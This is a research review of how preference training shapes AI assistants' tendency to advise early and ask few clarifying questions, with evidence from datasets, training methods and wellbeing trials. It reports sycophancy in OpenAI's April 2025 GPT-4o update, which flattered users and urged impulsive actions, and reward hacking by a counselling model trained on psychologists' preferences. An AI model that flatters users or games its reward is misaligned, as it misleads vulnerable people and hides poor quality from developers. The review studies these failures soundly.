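| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps instead of abstract advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 |
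| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

The feature in the first row is the closest to early advice. It appears in 24% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human choices that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. The 7 points are the difference between how often a reply wins when it has the feature (about 53.5%) and when the competing reply has it (about 46.5%). With β at 0.1, that difference would turn even odds into about 4 to 1, which is far below 58 to 1 but still a much stronger tendency than the raters had.

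The preference for bullet points may matter more. If people like lists for their format, a list of seven tips has an advantage over a one-line question whether or not the tips fit. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the people who rated Community Alignment replies preferred paragraphs.

In the Reddit data, by contrast, voters preferred encouragement or a personal story to practical guidance, so training on those votes alone could produce an assistant that offers too little help. Developers often combine datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that opposing preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. The overall effect on early advice would depend on the mixture.

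These figures are associations, so the features may not have caused people's choices. The datasets also cover many subjects, from politics to holiday recommendations. Someone who dislikes a clarifying question about a recipe might welcome one about a failing marriage, and these averages don't separate the two.

Votes on Chatbot Arena show only a slight dislike of replies that end with a follow-up question. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed about 10,000 conversations from 2024 and scored traits from −1 (always discouraged) to 1 (always encouraged). Ending with a follow-up question was among the five most discouraged traits but scored only −0.03. Voters' preference for structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) was much clearer. A polite offer of more help at the end of an answer also counts as a follow-up question, so the −0.03 is a poor guide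 to how voters feel about questions that explore the user's problem.

The strength of these preferences depends on who is choosing. In another dataset that Findeis and colleagues studied, the preference for verbose replies scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of choices by human experts, 0.37 in both sets by non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer who replaces people with a model might therefore reinforce the same habits slightly more. Expertise alone doesn't solve the problem, since a reward model that Baldo and colleagues built on psychologists' preferences led to stacked questions, long restatements and lecturing while benchmark quality fell.

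### Do newer models still ask too little?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations with OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users had to clarify something in 6% of theirs. Users asked follow-up questions about 16 times as often as the assistants did. Like Mistral after preference training, the assistants often acknowledged what users said, which could make users wrongly believe they had been understood.

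According to the paper's abstract, the models are three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in this comparison are the assistants' own users. In a third dataset, where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, though the tasks were mostly bookings and travel enquiries, which may not need much clarification. AI and human assistants differed more in how often they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which the AI assistants did in 45% of their turns and the people playing assistants did in 5%.

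*Navigating Rifts* also includes a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from real conversations. Some are clear requests that need no questions, while others are vague, such as one from a user asking what to do about a friend who won't help. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly avoided questions in 96% of the clear cases but asked the appropriate kind of question in only 2% of the others. Extra reasoning ability didn't help, since o3-mini and GPT-4o had identical scores.

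Messages were counted as needing a question if a forecasting model had correctly predicted that the user would go on to clarify, correct or add something. This is a reasonable guide, but some users may have been happy to get a quick first answer and refine it afterwards. The overall conclusion probably still holds, because a score of 2% is so low.

Shaikh and colleagues don't isolate preference training as the cause, and they mention another possible one. Models tend to follow instructions even before being trained to, probably because the text they learn from contains so many instructional articles. An article on sleeping better gives tips without asking the reader anything. This could explain why Llama already asked so few follow-up questions before preference training.

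Some more recent models are better at deciding when to ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) credits models for finding out what a user meant and deducts some credit for unnecessary turns. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible result, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on one of the main measures. K2-Think V2 usually worked out what the user wanted but had a strongly negative score because it took too many turns. The test used factual questions, so it doesn't show how these models would respond to someone in distress, but it is evidence against the idea that current training always produces models that ask too little.

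Training has also changed since 2023. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes preference training as one of three main methods for turning a model into a useful assistant, alongside training on examples and training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Baldo and colleagues say that checkable rewards have largely replaced preference models in reinforcement learning, but that the latter remain useful for open-ended tasks such as counselling. Nobody can test an assistant's understanding of a woman's sleep problem as they can test code. Preferences may therefore still shape these conversations, even if they now play a smaller part in training overall.

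None of these later studies repeats the checkpoint experiment on a current model. They show that the preferences still exist and that many assistants still ask few questions, but the evidence that the preferences cause this comes mainly from two 7-billion-parameter models.

### When approval rewards agreement

An assistant can also win approval by agreeing with the user, without offering any solution. The woman might well prefer being told that her brother is selfish to being asked what he had said. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which replies people chose in the HH-RLHF data, the same dataset that favours direct advice over clarifying questions.

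Careful instructions to raters may reduce this bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told raters to focus on the substance of replies and write down the reasons for their choices. Only 1.4% of the reasons mentioned factors related to sycophancy, and 5.9% mentioned style. The paper takes this as a sign that its guidance worked. The guidance may have worked, but people often don't know what influenced them, and few would write that they chose a reply because it was flattering.

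The best-known failure of this kind is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had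 no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update.

This episode is good evidence that user approval can reward the wrong thing in a real product. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI combined several changes in the update and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. The episode also doesn't show that approval leads to less advice, because urging someone to act on impulse is advice too, and it can come just as early as a list of sleep tips.

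Flattery and early solutions can appear in the same reply. In the Community Alignment data, people preferred actionable steps, bullet points and an optimistic tone that left out criticism. A reply that told the woman she was coping brilliantly and then listed seven tips would have all three features, which a question about her nights would lack.

A developer who only penalised solutions might therefore make the other error worse, because training would still reward approval and praise is an easy way to get it. Both errors can arise because people choose a reply before they know whether it helped. Similarly, participants in Nils and Rimé's experiment valued a sympathetic listener who had not helped them recover.

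### How strong is the case against preference training?

The evidence is strongest for style. In several datasets, people and model judges prefer replies that are direct, confident and well formatted, and many also prefer longer ones. A list of tips would fit these preferences, but so would a well-organised reply that came after five good questions.

There is moderate evidence that preference training discourages questions. Follow-up questions became less common in all three comparisons in *Grounding Gaps*, and both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF favour replies that don't ask questions. But the effects are fairly small, and training on other people's preferences can produce too many questions instead. Preference training doesn't seem to consistently penalise acknowledgements, which may be why assistants so often sound attentive without finding out much. There is also fairly good evidence, from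 both preference data and the GPT-4o update, that approval rewards agreement.

It is much less certain whether preference training makes solutions come earlier, because none of these studies measured their timing before and after training. Researchers could do this by saving a current model before and after preference training and having both versions talk to people with similar problems. They would record the turn of the first solution and how many questions the person had answered by then. If solutions came just as early before preference training, this tendency would have to come from the examples or text the model had already learned from.

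## Can training reward understanding without rewarding needless questions?

Training can teach a model to ask more useful questions, but trained models also tend to ask when nothing is unclear. Rewards based on how a conversation turns out work better than rewards for single replies. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions, coding and document writing, so it's uncertain how well these methods would serve someone in distress.

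### When is a question worth asking?

An assistant should ask when the chance of misreading the user, multiplied by the cost of misreading them, exceeds the cost of the question. This assumes that the user's answer removes all doubt. If it removes only some, the assistant should ask when

(p − p′) × L > c

Here p is the chance of misreading the user now, p′ is the chance after they answer, L is the harm from a misreading, and c is the time and effort the user spends reading and answering the question.

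The woman who can't sleep is better off if the assistant asks a question first. In the illustrative odds used earlier, tips have an 80% chance of not fitting her situation, which falls to 20% once she has explained her nights. If tips that don't fit waste an hour of her evening and answering a question takes two minutes, asking saves her (0.8 − 0.2) × 60 = 36 minutes on average, far more than the two minutes she spends answering.

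Someone who asks how long melatonin takes to work should get an immediate answer. There may be a 5% chance that they mean nights of use rather than minutes after a tablet, and if the assistant guesses wrong, they spend three minutes reading the answer and writing back. Even a clarifying question that removed all doubt would save them only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 minutes on average, and it would take them about a minute to answer.

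*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same rule in terms of how ambiguous the request is, how much a mistake would matter, and how much effort the question demands. High stakes can justify a question even when a misreading is unlikely. An assistant that is 95% sure a user can safely confront her husband about reading her messages should still ask whether she is afraid of him.

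Users can also give misleading answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns assistants that remember their users' preferences, includes this risk in its rule for when to ask. The assistant should ask when the chance of error exceeds the burden of asking, as a fraction of the harm from an error, plus the chance that the reply misleads. If asking is 5% as bad as making an error and people answer wrongly 10% of the time, the question is worth asking only when the chance of error is above 15%. A user whose new medicine keeps her awake might blame stress, in which case asking her about the cause would gain little.

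The rule changes again if users correct mistakes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that answering first can be better when a correction takes little effort. If the woman would immediately reply that the phone has to stay by her bed, a bad tip wastes perhaps two minutes of her time instead of 60. Asking would save only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes, so the assistant should give its best guess. But a user who says "Thanks, I'll try that" still loses the hour. With these numbers, answering first is better only if at least about 98% of users in her position would correct the assistant.

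The hardest quantity to estimate is c. The students in Feng's study rated the same advice more highly when questions came before it, so some people may benefit from being asked. But the adolescent who left therapy complaining about questions clearly found them a burden. None of the training methods below measures c for people in distress.

### Judging a reply by what happens next

If people undervalue questions because they judge one reply at a time, one remedy is to let the conversation continue before judging. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, did this with short factual questions, many of which had several acceptable answers. They simulated a user for each answer. The model asked its clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the model gave each one a final answer.

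A clarifying question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score was the share of users it had already satisfied. Ties went to the direct answer, so a question was preferred only if it improved the result. Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on these preferences with DPO. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the ones users wanted, where 100 is a perfect match.

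| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on outcomes added 5 to 7 points to the scores of the models that always asked questions. An ordinary reward model, which scored the questions without seeing what followed, helped Llama 2 a little and made Llama 3 slightly worse. This supports the idea that people and models judging single replies can't easily tell which questions are useful.

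The models learned much less about when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, it answered directly 44% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for random choices at the same rate. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choice. It did somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%).

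Some of the benefit of asking may come from hints in the simulated users' replies. These users knew the answers, although the researchers removed replies that stated them outright. Always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that people had labelled unambiguous.

### Rewards over several turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer tasks. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over these possible continuations, of

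task success − length penalty + interactivity

The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates interactivity.

In one example of why the extra turns matter, a user wanted code to split a text file into words but left several choices open. One reply guessed at them and gave code that looked complete but was wrong, while another asked about them. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the question scored much higher when the reward was based on the conversation two or three turns ahead.

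Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on document editing, coding and mathematics. Task performance was on average 18.5% better than the best baseline. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but this gain is less informative because training rewarded interactivity directly.

They then gave the version trained on coding a different test, made up of ambiguous and clear questions about a passage of text.

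| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when it was clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on what users ask. If one message in ten is ambiguous, the training adds about 4 useful questions and 16 needless ones per 100 messages. It is worthwhile only if a useful question helps the user at least 4.4 times as much as a needless one inconveniences them. In the sleep example, the woman gained a net 34 minutes from the question, 17 times the two minutes a needless one takes. But CollabLLM would annoy someone who mostly asks about melatonin doses and bus times.

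Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than people who used the untrained model. One user said that it made you think of "things you never thought of", though some complained that it asked for information they had already given. The faster finish suggests that the questions saved more time than they took. But people can quickly tell whether help with a blog post was any good, and they can't do that with advice about a marriage.

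*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to emotional support. Its system, AFlow, has language models play the person seeking help and the supporter, and tries different support strategies at each point in the conversation. A third model rates the supporter's replies for empathy, information, naturalness and choice of strategy. Each strategy's value comes from the ratings of up to three later turns, so a question can earn credit for the better reply it makes possible.

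On a standard collection of support conversations, AFlow picked the same strategy as the human supporter 65.1% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the best earlier system and 58.4% for GPT-4o. The gain is modest, and it measures how closely AFlow matched the transcripts, not whether anyone felt better or got advice that suited them. The figure also combines all the strategies, so it doesn't show whether AFlow made its suggestions later.

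### Penalties for answering early and charges for asking

A more direct approach is to penalise early answers. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed details needed to answer exam-style questions, mostly in mathematics and medicine, and used a list of those details as a rubric. A judge model played the user and revealed a detail only when asked about it.

| What the model did | Reward |
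| --- | --- |
| Answered before its last turn | −2.0 |
| Asked about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asked about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asked about all of them in one turn | 1.0 |
| Gave a correct final answer | 1.0 |
| Gave a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Was still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 61.5% of these incomplete questions correctly, up from 33.2%. It gave 67.9% of its answers only after obtaining every missing detail, up from 21.4%. It also asked a redundant question in 3.0% of conversations, up from 0.3%. The judge that supplied the rewards also scored these tests, so the model may have learned some of that judge's preferences.

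On another set of tasks, the untrained model answered every clear request without asking anything, but the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. The reported percentages are all consistent with a set of only eight clear tasks, so the drop may be from eight tasks to five. Still, a drop makes sense because every training question had something missing or wrong, so the model had no examples of complete requests to learn from.

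This reward would also need changing before anyone used it for personal conversations. It is highest when a model asks about every missing detail in one turn, which encourages the model to stack questions. That suits a doctor's intake form, but a tired carer who gets six questions at once may answer one and ignore the rest. The method also depends on a list of what is missing, which nobody has for a problem like a failing marriage.

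A developer can discourage needless questions and text by penalising them. The benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* deducts points for all the text a model writes, and for questions that miss the point or come after the meaning is already clear. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout worked out the user's meaning about equally often (79.3% and 79.5%), but GPT-4.1 scored 0.66 out of a possible 1 and Scout scored 0.44. Scout averaged 2.1 turns, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1.

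These scores fell when the simulated user was difficult. Qwen 3.5 Flash's score dropped from 0.57 to 0.43 when the user gave vague replies, and to 0.40 when the user contradicted themselves. People in distress are often vague, so a fixed penalty could push a model to give up on the users it understands least. A penalty on text length would usefully discourage long lists of tips, but it would also discourage a kind sentence. The benchmark is currently used only to test models, though its creators hope to use the score for training.

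### What happened when psychologists set the reward

In an October 2026 study, Baldo and colleagues tested whether expert preferences could provide a safe reward for counselling. They trained a reward model on about 30,000 examples of clinical psychologists' preferences. They then used it to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that already had some clinical tuning, to write the next reply in counselling conversations. Qwen wrote 16 replies to each conversation, and training made those that scored above average more likely.

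The reward kept rising over the 200 training steps, but the model's score on MindEval, the benchmark with simulated patients, peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. This is reward hacking, in which a model's replies gain features that raise its reward without making the replies better.

Many of these features were harmless in a single reply. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The model also asked several questions at once, restated at length what the person had just told it, and explained the science behind simple exercises. By the end, more than 90% of replies contained at least one of the faults the researchers' method identified, and the average was over four per reply.

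That method, Dynalize, writes penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, looks for faults in those that scored well, and may add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks each reply against the list, and the reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

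| Training | Best MindEval score | Average over last 50 steps | Final step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

The score in the run with penalties still fell slightly from its peak, but it ended higher than the other run's best. Ratings of the same conversations by two other judge models showed gaps at least as large. Most of the improvement was in style. The rating for avoiding faults typical of AI rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while the rating for therapeutic relationship and alliance rose from 3.51 to 3.79.

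Baldo and colleagues also tried two other fixes. In one, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and was rewarded with the average of the reward model's scores for them. MindEval performance again rose and then fell, so training over several turns isn't enough if each reply is still rewarded for looking good. CollabLLM's reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out, which should be harder to satisfy with a well-phrased reply. In the other fix, they retrained the reward model on 15,000 extra pairs that illustrated the faults, but the model trained against it learned to exploit new ones.

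### Did any penalty target early advice?

Across the three counselling runs, the system wrote 48 penalties, and none was for giving advice before exploring the person's situation. The closest, "Overly directive action prescription", came from the run with the retrained reward model. It penalises a detailed plan given "instead of asking a question or collaboratively exploring how to implement it". This penalty concerns how to carry out a plan, and a reply could avoid it even if the model did not know whether the plan suited the person. Another penalty applies when a reply turns to future plans while the person is still talking about the present or recent past. Others penalise numbered protocols and menus of suggestions for their form.

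Some penalties might discourage exploration. One applies to long explanations, partly because they delay the call to action. Another applies when a reply paraphrases what the person said before asking the next question. Under the MITI, this is a reflection followed by a question, which is usually good practice. A system that removes verbal habits could therefore also remove some reflective listening.

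The absence of a penalty has two plausible explanations. The psychologists may not have favoured early advice, so the reward model did not reward the policy for offering it. Or the method may have missed early advice, which is most obvious in the first reply, because the training conversations were often already under way.

In one of the four published comparisons, the models differed in when they gave advice. A person said that their irritation "kinda took over". The model trained without penalties summarised the week, turned to a family brunch that morning and offered three things to try. The model trained with penalties asked what it had looked like when the irritation took over. The researchers chose the example, so it shows only that the penalties can have this effect.

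Four of the five authors work for Sword Health, which also built MindEval. The counselling conversations and reward model are private, so outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment. No patients judged the replies. An experiment in creative writing used a public reward model and produced the same pattern, which makes the general finding about reward hacking more credible than the exact size of the improvement in counselling.

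### Could a prompt or a calculation do the job?

Instructing a model takes less work than training it, but instructions mostly change how often the model asks questions. Chiu and colleagues got GPT-4 to ask many more questions by telling it to. *Grounding Gaps* found that prompting added questions, but not at the points where human supporters would ask them.

In the writing study, people took about 6% longer with an untrained model told to ask questions than with the same model without that instruction, judging by the reported time savings. One person complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Models prompted to reason about whether a question was ambiguous did no better than chance in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Explaining the task to models helped slightly in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, raising Qwen 3.5 Flash's score from 0.57 to 0.59.

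Reasoning for longer doesn't seem to help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

A more promising alternative is to have the model apply the ask-or-answer rule explicitly. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) tested an early version of this idea by estimating how uncertain a model was about the user's intent. With a limit of one question for every ten requests, asking where uncertainty was highest gave twice the benefit of asking at random.

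Later systems also estimate how much a question would help. In Dong and colleagues' method, a model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and estimates how much the possible answers to a question would improve its final choice. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Across games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

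Nguyen-Hien and colleagues got similar results for household tasks. Their system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. When users could easily correct a mistake, the system often answered first.

These methods need a way to score the final choice, which is easy when someone is choosing a flight but hard when they are grieving. The version that Dong and colleagues tested also asks only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. It could ask "Is it noise that keeps you awake?" but not "What keeps you awake?" Only the open question invites the woman to mention her mother's dementia if the assistant hasn't already thought of it.

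### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

Developers also write down how their assistants should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) rules out using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. The first commitment is relevant to personal decisions, which an assistant could easily take over, and the second to crises.

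*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, lists more specific rules, including supporting users in mental health discussions and stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate". The rule about questions is only a guideline, so it is easier to override than the rule about mental health. Stating an assumption is a sensible compromise when a question isn't worth the user's time. An assistant that wrote "I'm assuming you can leave your phone in another room" would at least have prompted the woman to correct it.

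*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a broader aim. Anthropic hopes that Claude will be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world, like a person who has good values and is also excellent at their job. A good adviser would find out what was wrong before suggesting a remedy. But the aim is too general to determine how much an assistant should ask, and a developer still has to turn it into rewards and tests.

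Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already said in early 2025 that its models shouldn't be sycophantic, but the company released a GPT-4o update that April without a specific test for sycophancy. A guideline about clarifying questions needs a test too, and the test should include requests that a model should answer immediately. Otherwise, a model could pass by asking everyone questions.

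## What do early advice and felt alliance do to users' wellbeing?

Talking to an assistant often lifts people's mood for a while, but it seems to do little for their wellbeing weeks later, except when compared with no help at all. In the trials that tested it, making users feel more understood did not leave them better off. The harm from early advice is still mostly an inference, because nobody seems to have run a trial that gives some people an assistant that explores the problem first and others one that advises at once, then checks on both groups weeks later.

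### Mood just after a chat

Short-term relief is the easiest effect to find. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people either had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics or wrote about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot group reported more happiness. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) compared replies about verbal harassment from language models, human experts and non-experts. People rated their ability to cope at 5.45 on average after reading a model's reply and 3.83 after an expert's, a very large difference (1.15 standard deviations). These ratings were taken just after reading, so they don't show whether people coped better.

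A supportive chatbot can ease users' negative mood without making them less lonely, so measuring only mood can overstate its benefit. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, followed 296 students for two weeks of their first semester at university. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate their feelings and check in on them. Others texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But over the two weeks, only the students who texted a stranger became less lonely.

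### Trials against no treatment

Chatbots built for mental health treatment have produced benefits that last for weeks. The best-known trial, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Dartmouth, which ran the trial, reports significant improvements in symptoms in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

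The trial's waiting list is a weak comparison, as *Blocking the Reflection* also mentions. People on the list know they are missing the treatment, and some may put off looking for other help. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of Therabot's replies from the effect of having something hopeful to do each day. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) has the same limitation because it compared students using the wellbeing app Flourish with students on a waiting list.

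*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 21 studies of adolescents and young adults. Distress fell by 0.35 standard deviations more among chatbot users than in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.46). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up less distressed than about 64% of the comparison group. One statistical test suggested that some unfavourable studies had gone unpublished, though correcting for this hardly changed the estimate.

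General assistants may reduce symptoms of depression about as much as treatment chatbots do. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to no chatbot. After three weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 2.7 points more in the therapy chatbot group, and 2.5 points more in the ChatGPT group, than in the group without a chatbot. These effects are moderate (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations) but smaller than the 3.3 points that researchers usually treat as the smallest change that matters to patients. Neither chatbot clearly improved general wellbeing or anxiety. In the therapy chatbot group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group, and more than a third of all participants did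 not answer the final survey.

### Trials against another conversation

The benefits mostly disappear in trials where everyone talks to an assistant and only the topic or style differs. Three large trials used this design. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, had people either discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o or chat with it about hobbies. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a model was steered towards building a relationship with the user. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), varied the topic and whether people typed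 or spoke.

| Trial | People | Use of the assistant | Result at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice no better or worse than hobbies (−0.02; interval −0.07 to 0.04) |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes every weekday for 4 weeks | Warmer model made no difference to emotional health (0.00; −0.05 to 0.05); emotional topics slightly worse than politics (−0.06) |
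| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | Personal topics slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic (β = 0.03) |

Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o scored slightly lower on wellbeing than the hobby group (−0.09). Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but this figure is only a difference between the groups. In their discussion, they say that both kinds of conversation gave people a temporary lift. The hobby chats gave a bigger one.

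None of these three trials randomly assigned anyone to go without an assistant, so they can't show whether using one is better than nothing. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but participants also spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with 1,506 others who had talked to the model only once. A month of emotional conversations left people no better off than a single chat, while a month of political conversations seemed to help a little. People weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

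The participants were also mostly ordinary adults who talked to an assistant because a researcher had asked them to. Someone with mild problems has little room to improve, and a scheduled chat about a set topic may help less than one a person starts when they feel bad. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same arrangement of topics, and its main conclusion is that choice matters.

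The two groups of trials are therefore compatible. Regular conversations with a chatbot may help people with symptoms more than waiting does, while different kinds of conversation have about the same effect on the average adult. The second finding gives some reason to doubt that an assistant's advice is what helps.

### People do follow the advice

In the UK trial, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, so the lack of a lasting benefit wasn't because people ignored it. Among those with the most severe problems, the figure was 62%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

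The woman with the sleepless nights may therefore mean it when she says "Thanks, I'll try that". This makes advice that doesn't fit her situation more harmful, because people will often act on an assistant's wrong guess.

Those who followed the advice reported better wellbeing at follow-up than those who didn't (a difference of 0.11), but the difference was at least as large for tips about hobbies (0.17). People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

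The advice did little obvious harm either. Between 6% and 8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety or got reliably worse, and the rate was similar in every group. However, the researchers filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, a protection ordinary users don't have.

### Does felt alliance predict the benefit?

Chatbot trials often measure alliance without testing its effects. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms*, a 2022 trial, lists working alliance among its "nonclinical metrics", alongside usability and acceptability. In the Therabot trial, according to Dartmouth, people said they could trust and communicate with the chatbot about as well as with a mental health professional. *Blocking the Reflection* goes too far in treating results like these as support for the idea that a strong alliance produces the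 benefit. When users report both a good alliance and fewer symptoms, the alliance may have helped, but they may also have warmed to the chatbot because they were getting better.

In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of the therapeutic process contribute to improvement. All 125 participants used the chatbot for two weeks, so if alliance and improvement were linked, either could have led to the other, as happens in human therapy. Distress can also distort this link, as it probably did among Clare's users.

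An experiment that deliberately strengthens the bond avoids these problems, and Kirk and colleagues came close to running one. They found a direction in Llama 3.1 70B's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, much as Zeng and colleagues did for clinicians' traits. They added or subtracted this direction in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and showed a personal interest in the user.

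Over four weeks, people who talked to the warmer versions felt more understood and connected than people who talked to the colder versions, by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale. The two groups did not differ in emotional or social health.

A rough calculation shows what to make of this. Suppose that ratings of feeling understood have a standard deviation of 25 points, so that the warmer versions raised them by about 0.41 standard deviations. In human therapy, early alliance ratings correlate with outcome at 0.22. If that whole correlation were causal and also applied to assistants, emotional health should have risen by

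0.41 × 0.22 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations

The upper limit of the trial's confidence interval for emotional health is 0.05, so feeling understood by an assistant probably helps people less than the human correlation would suggest.

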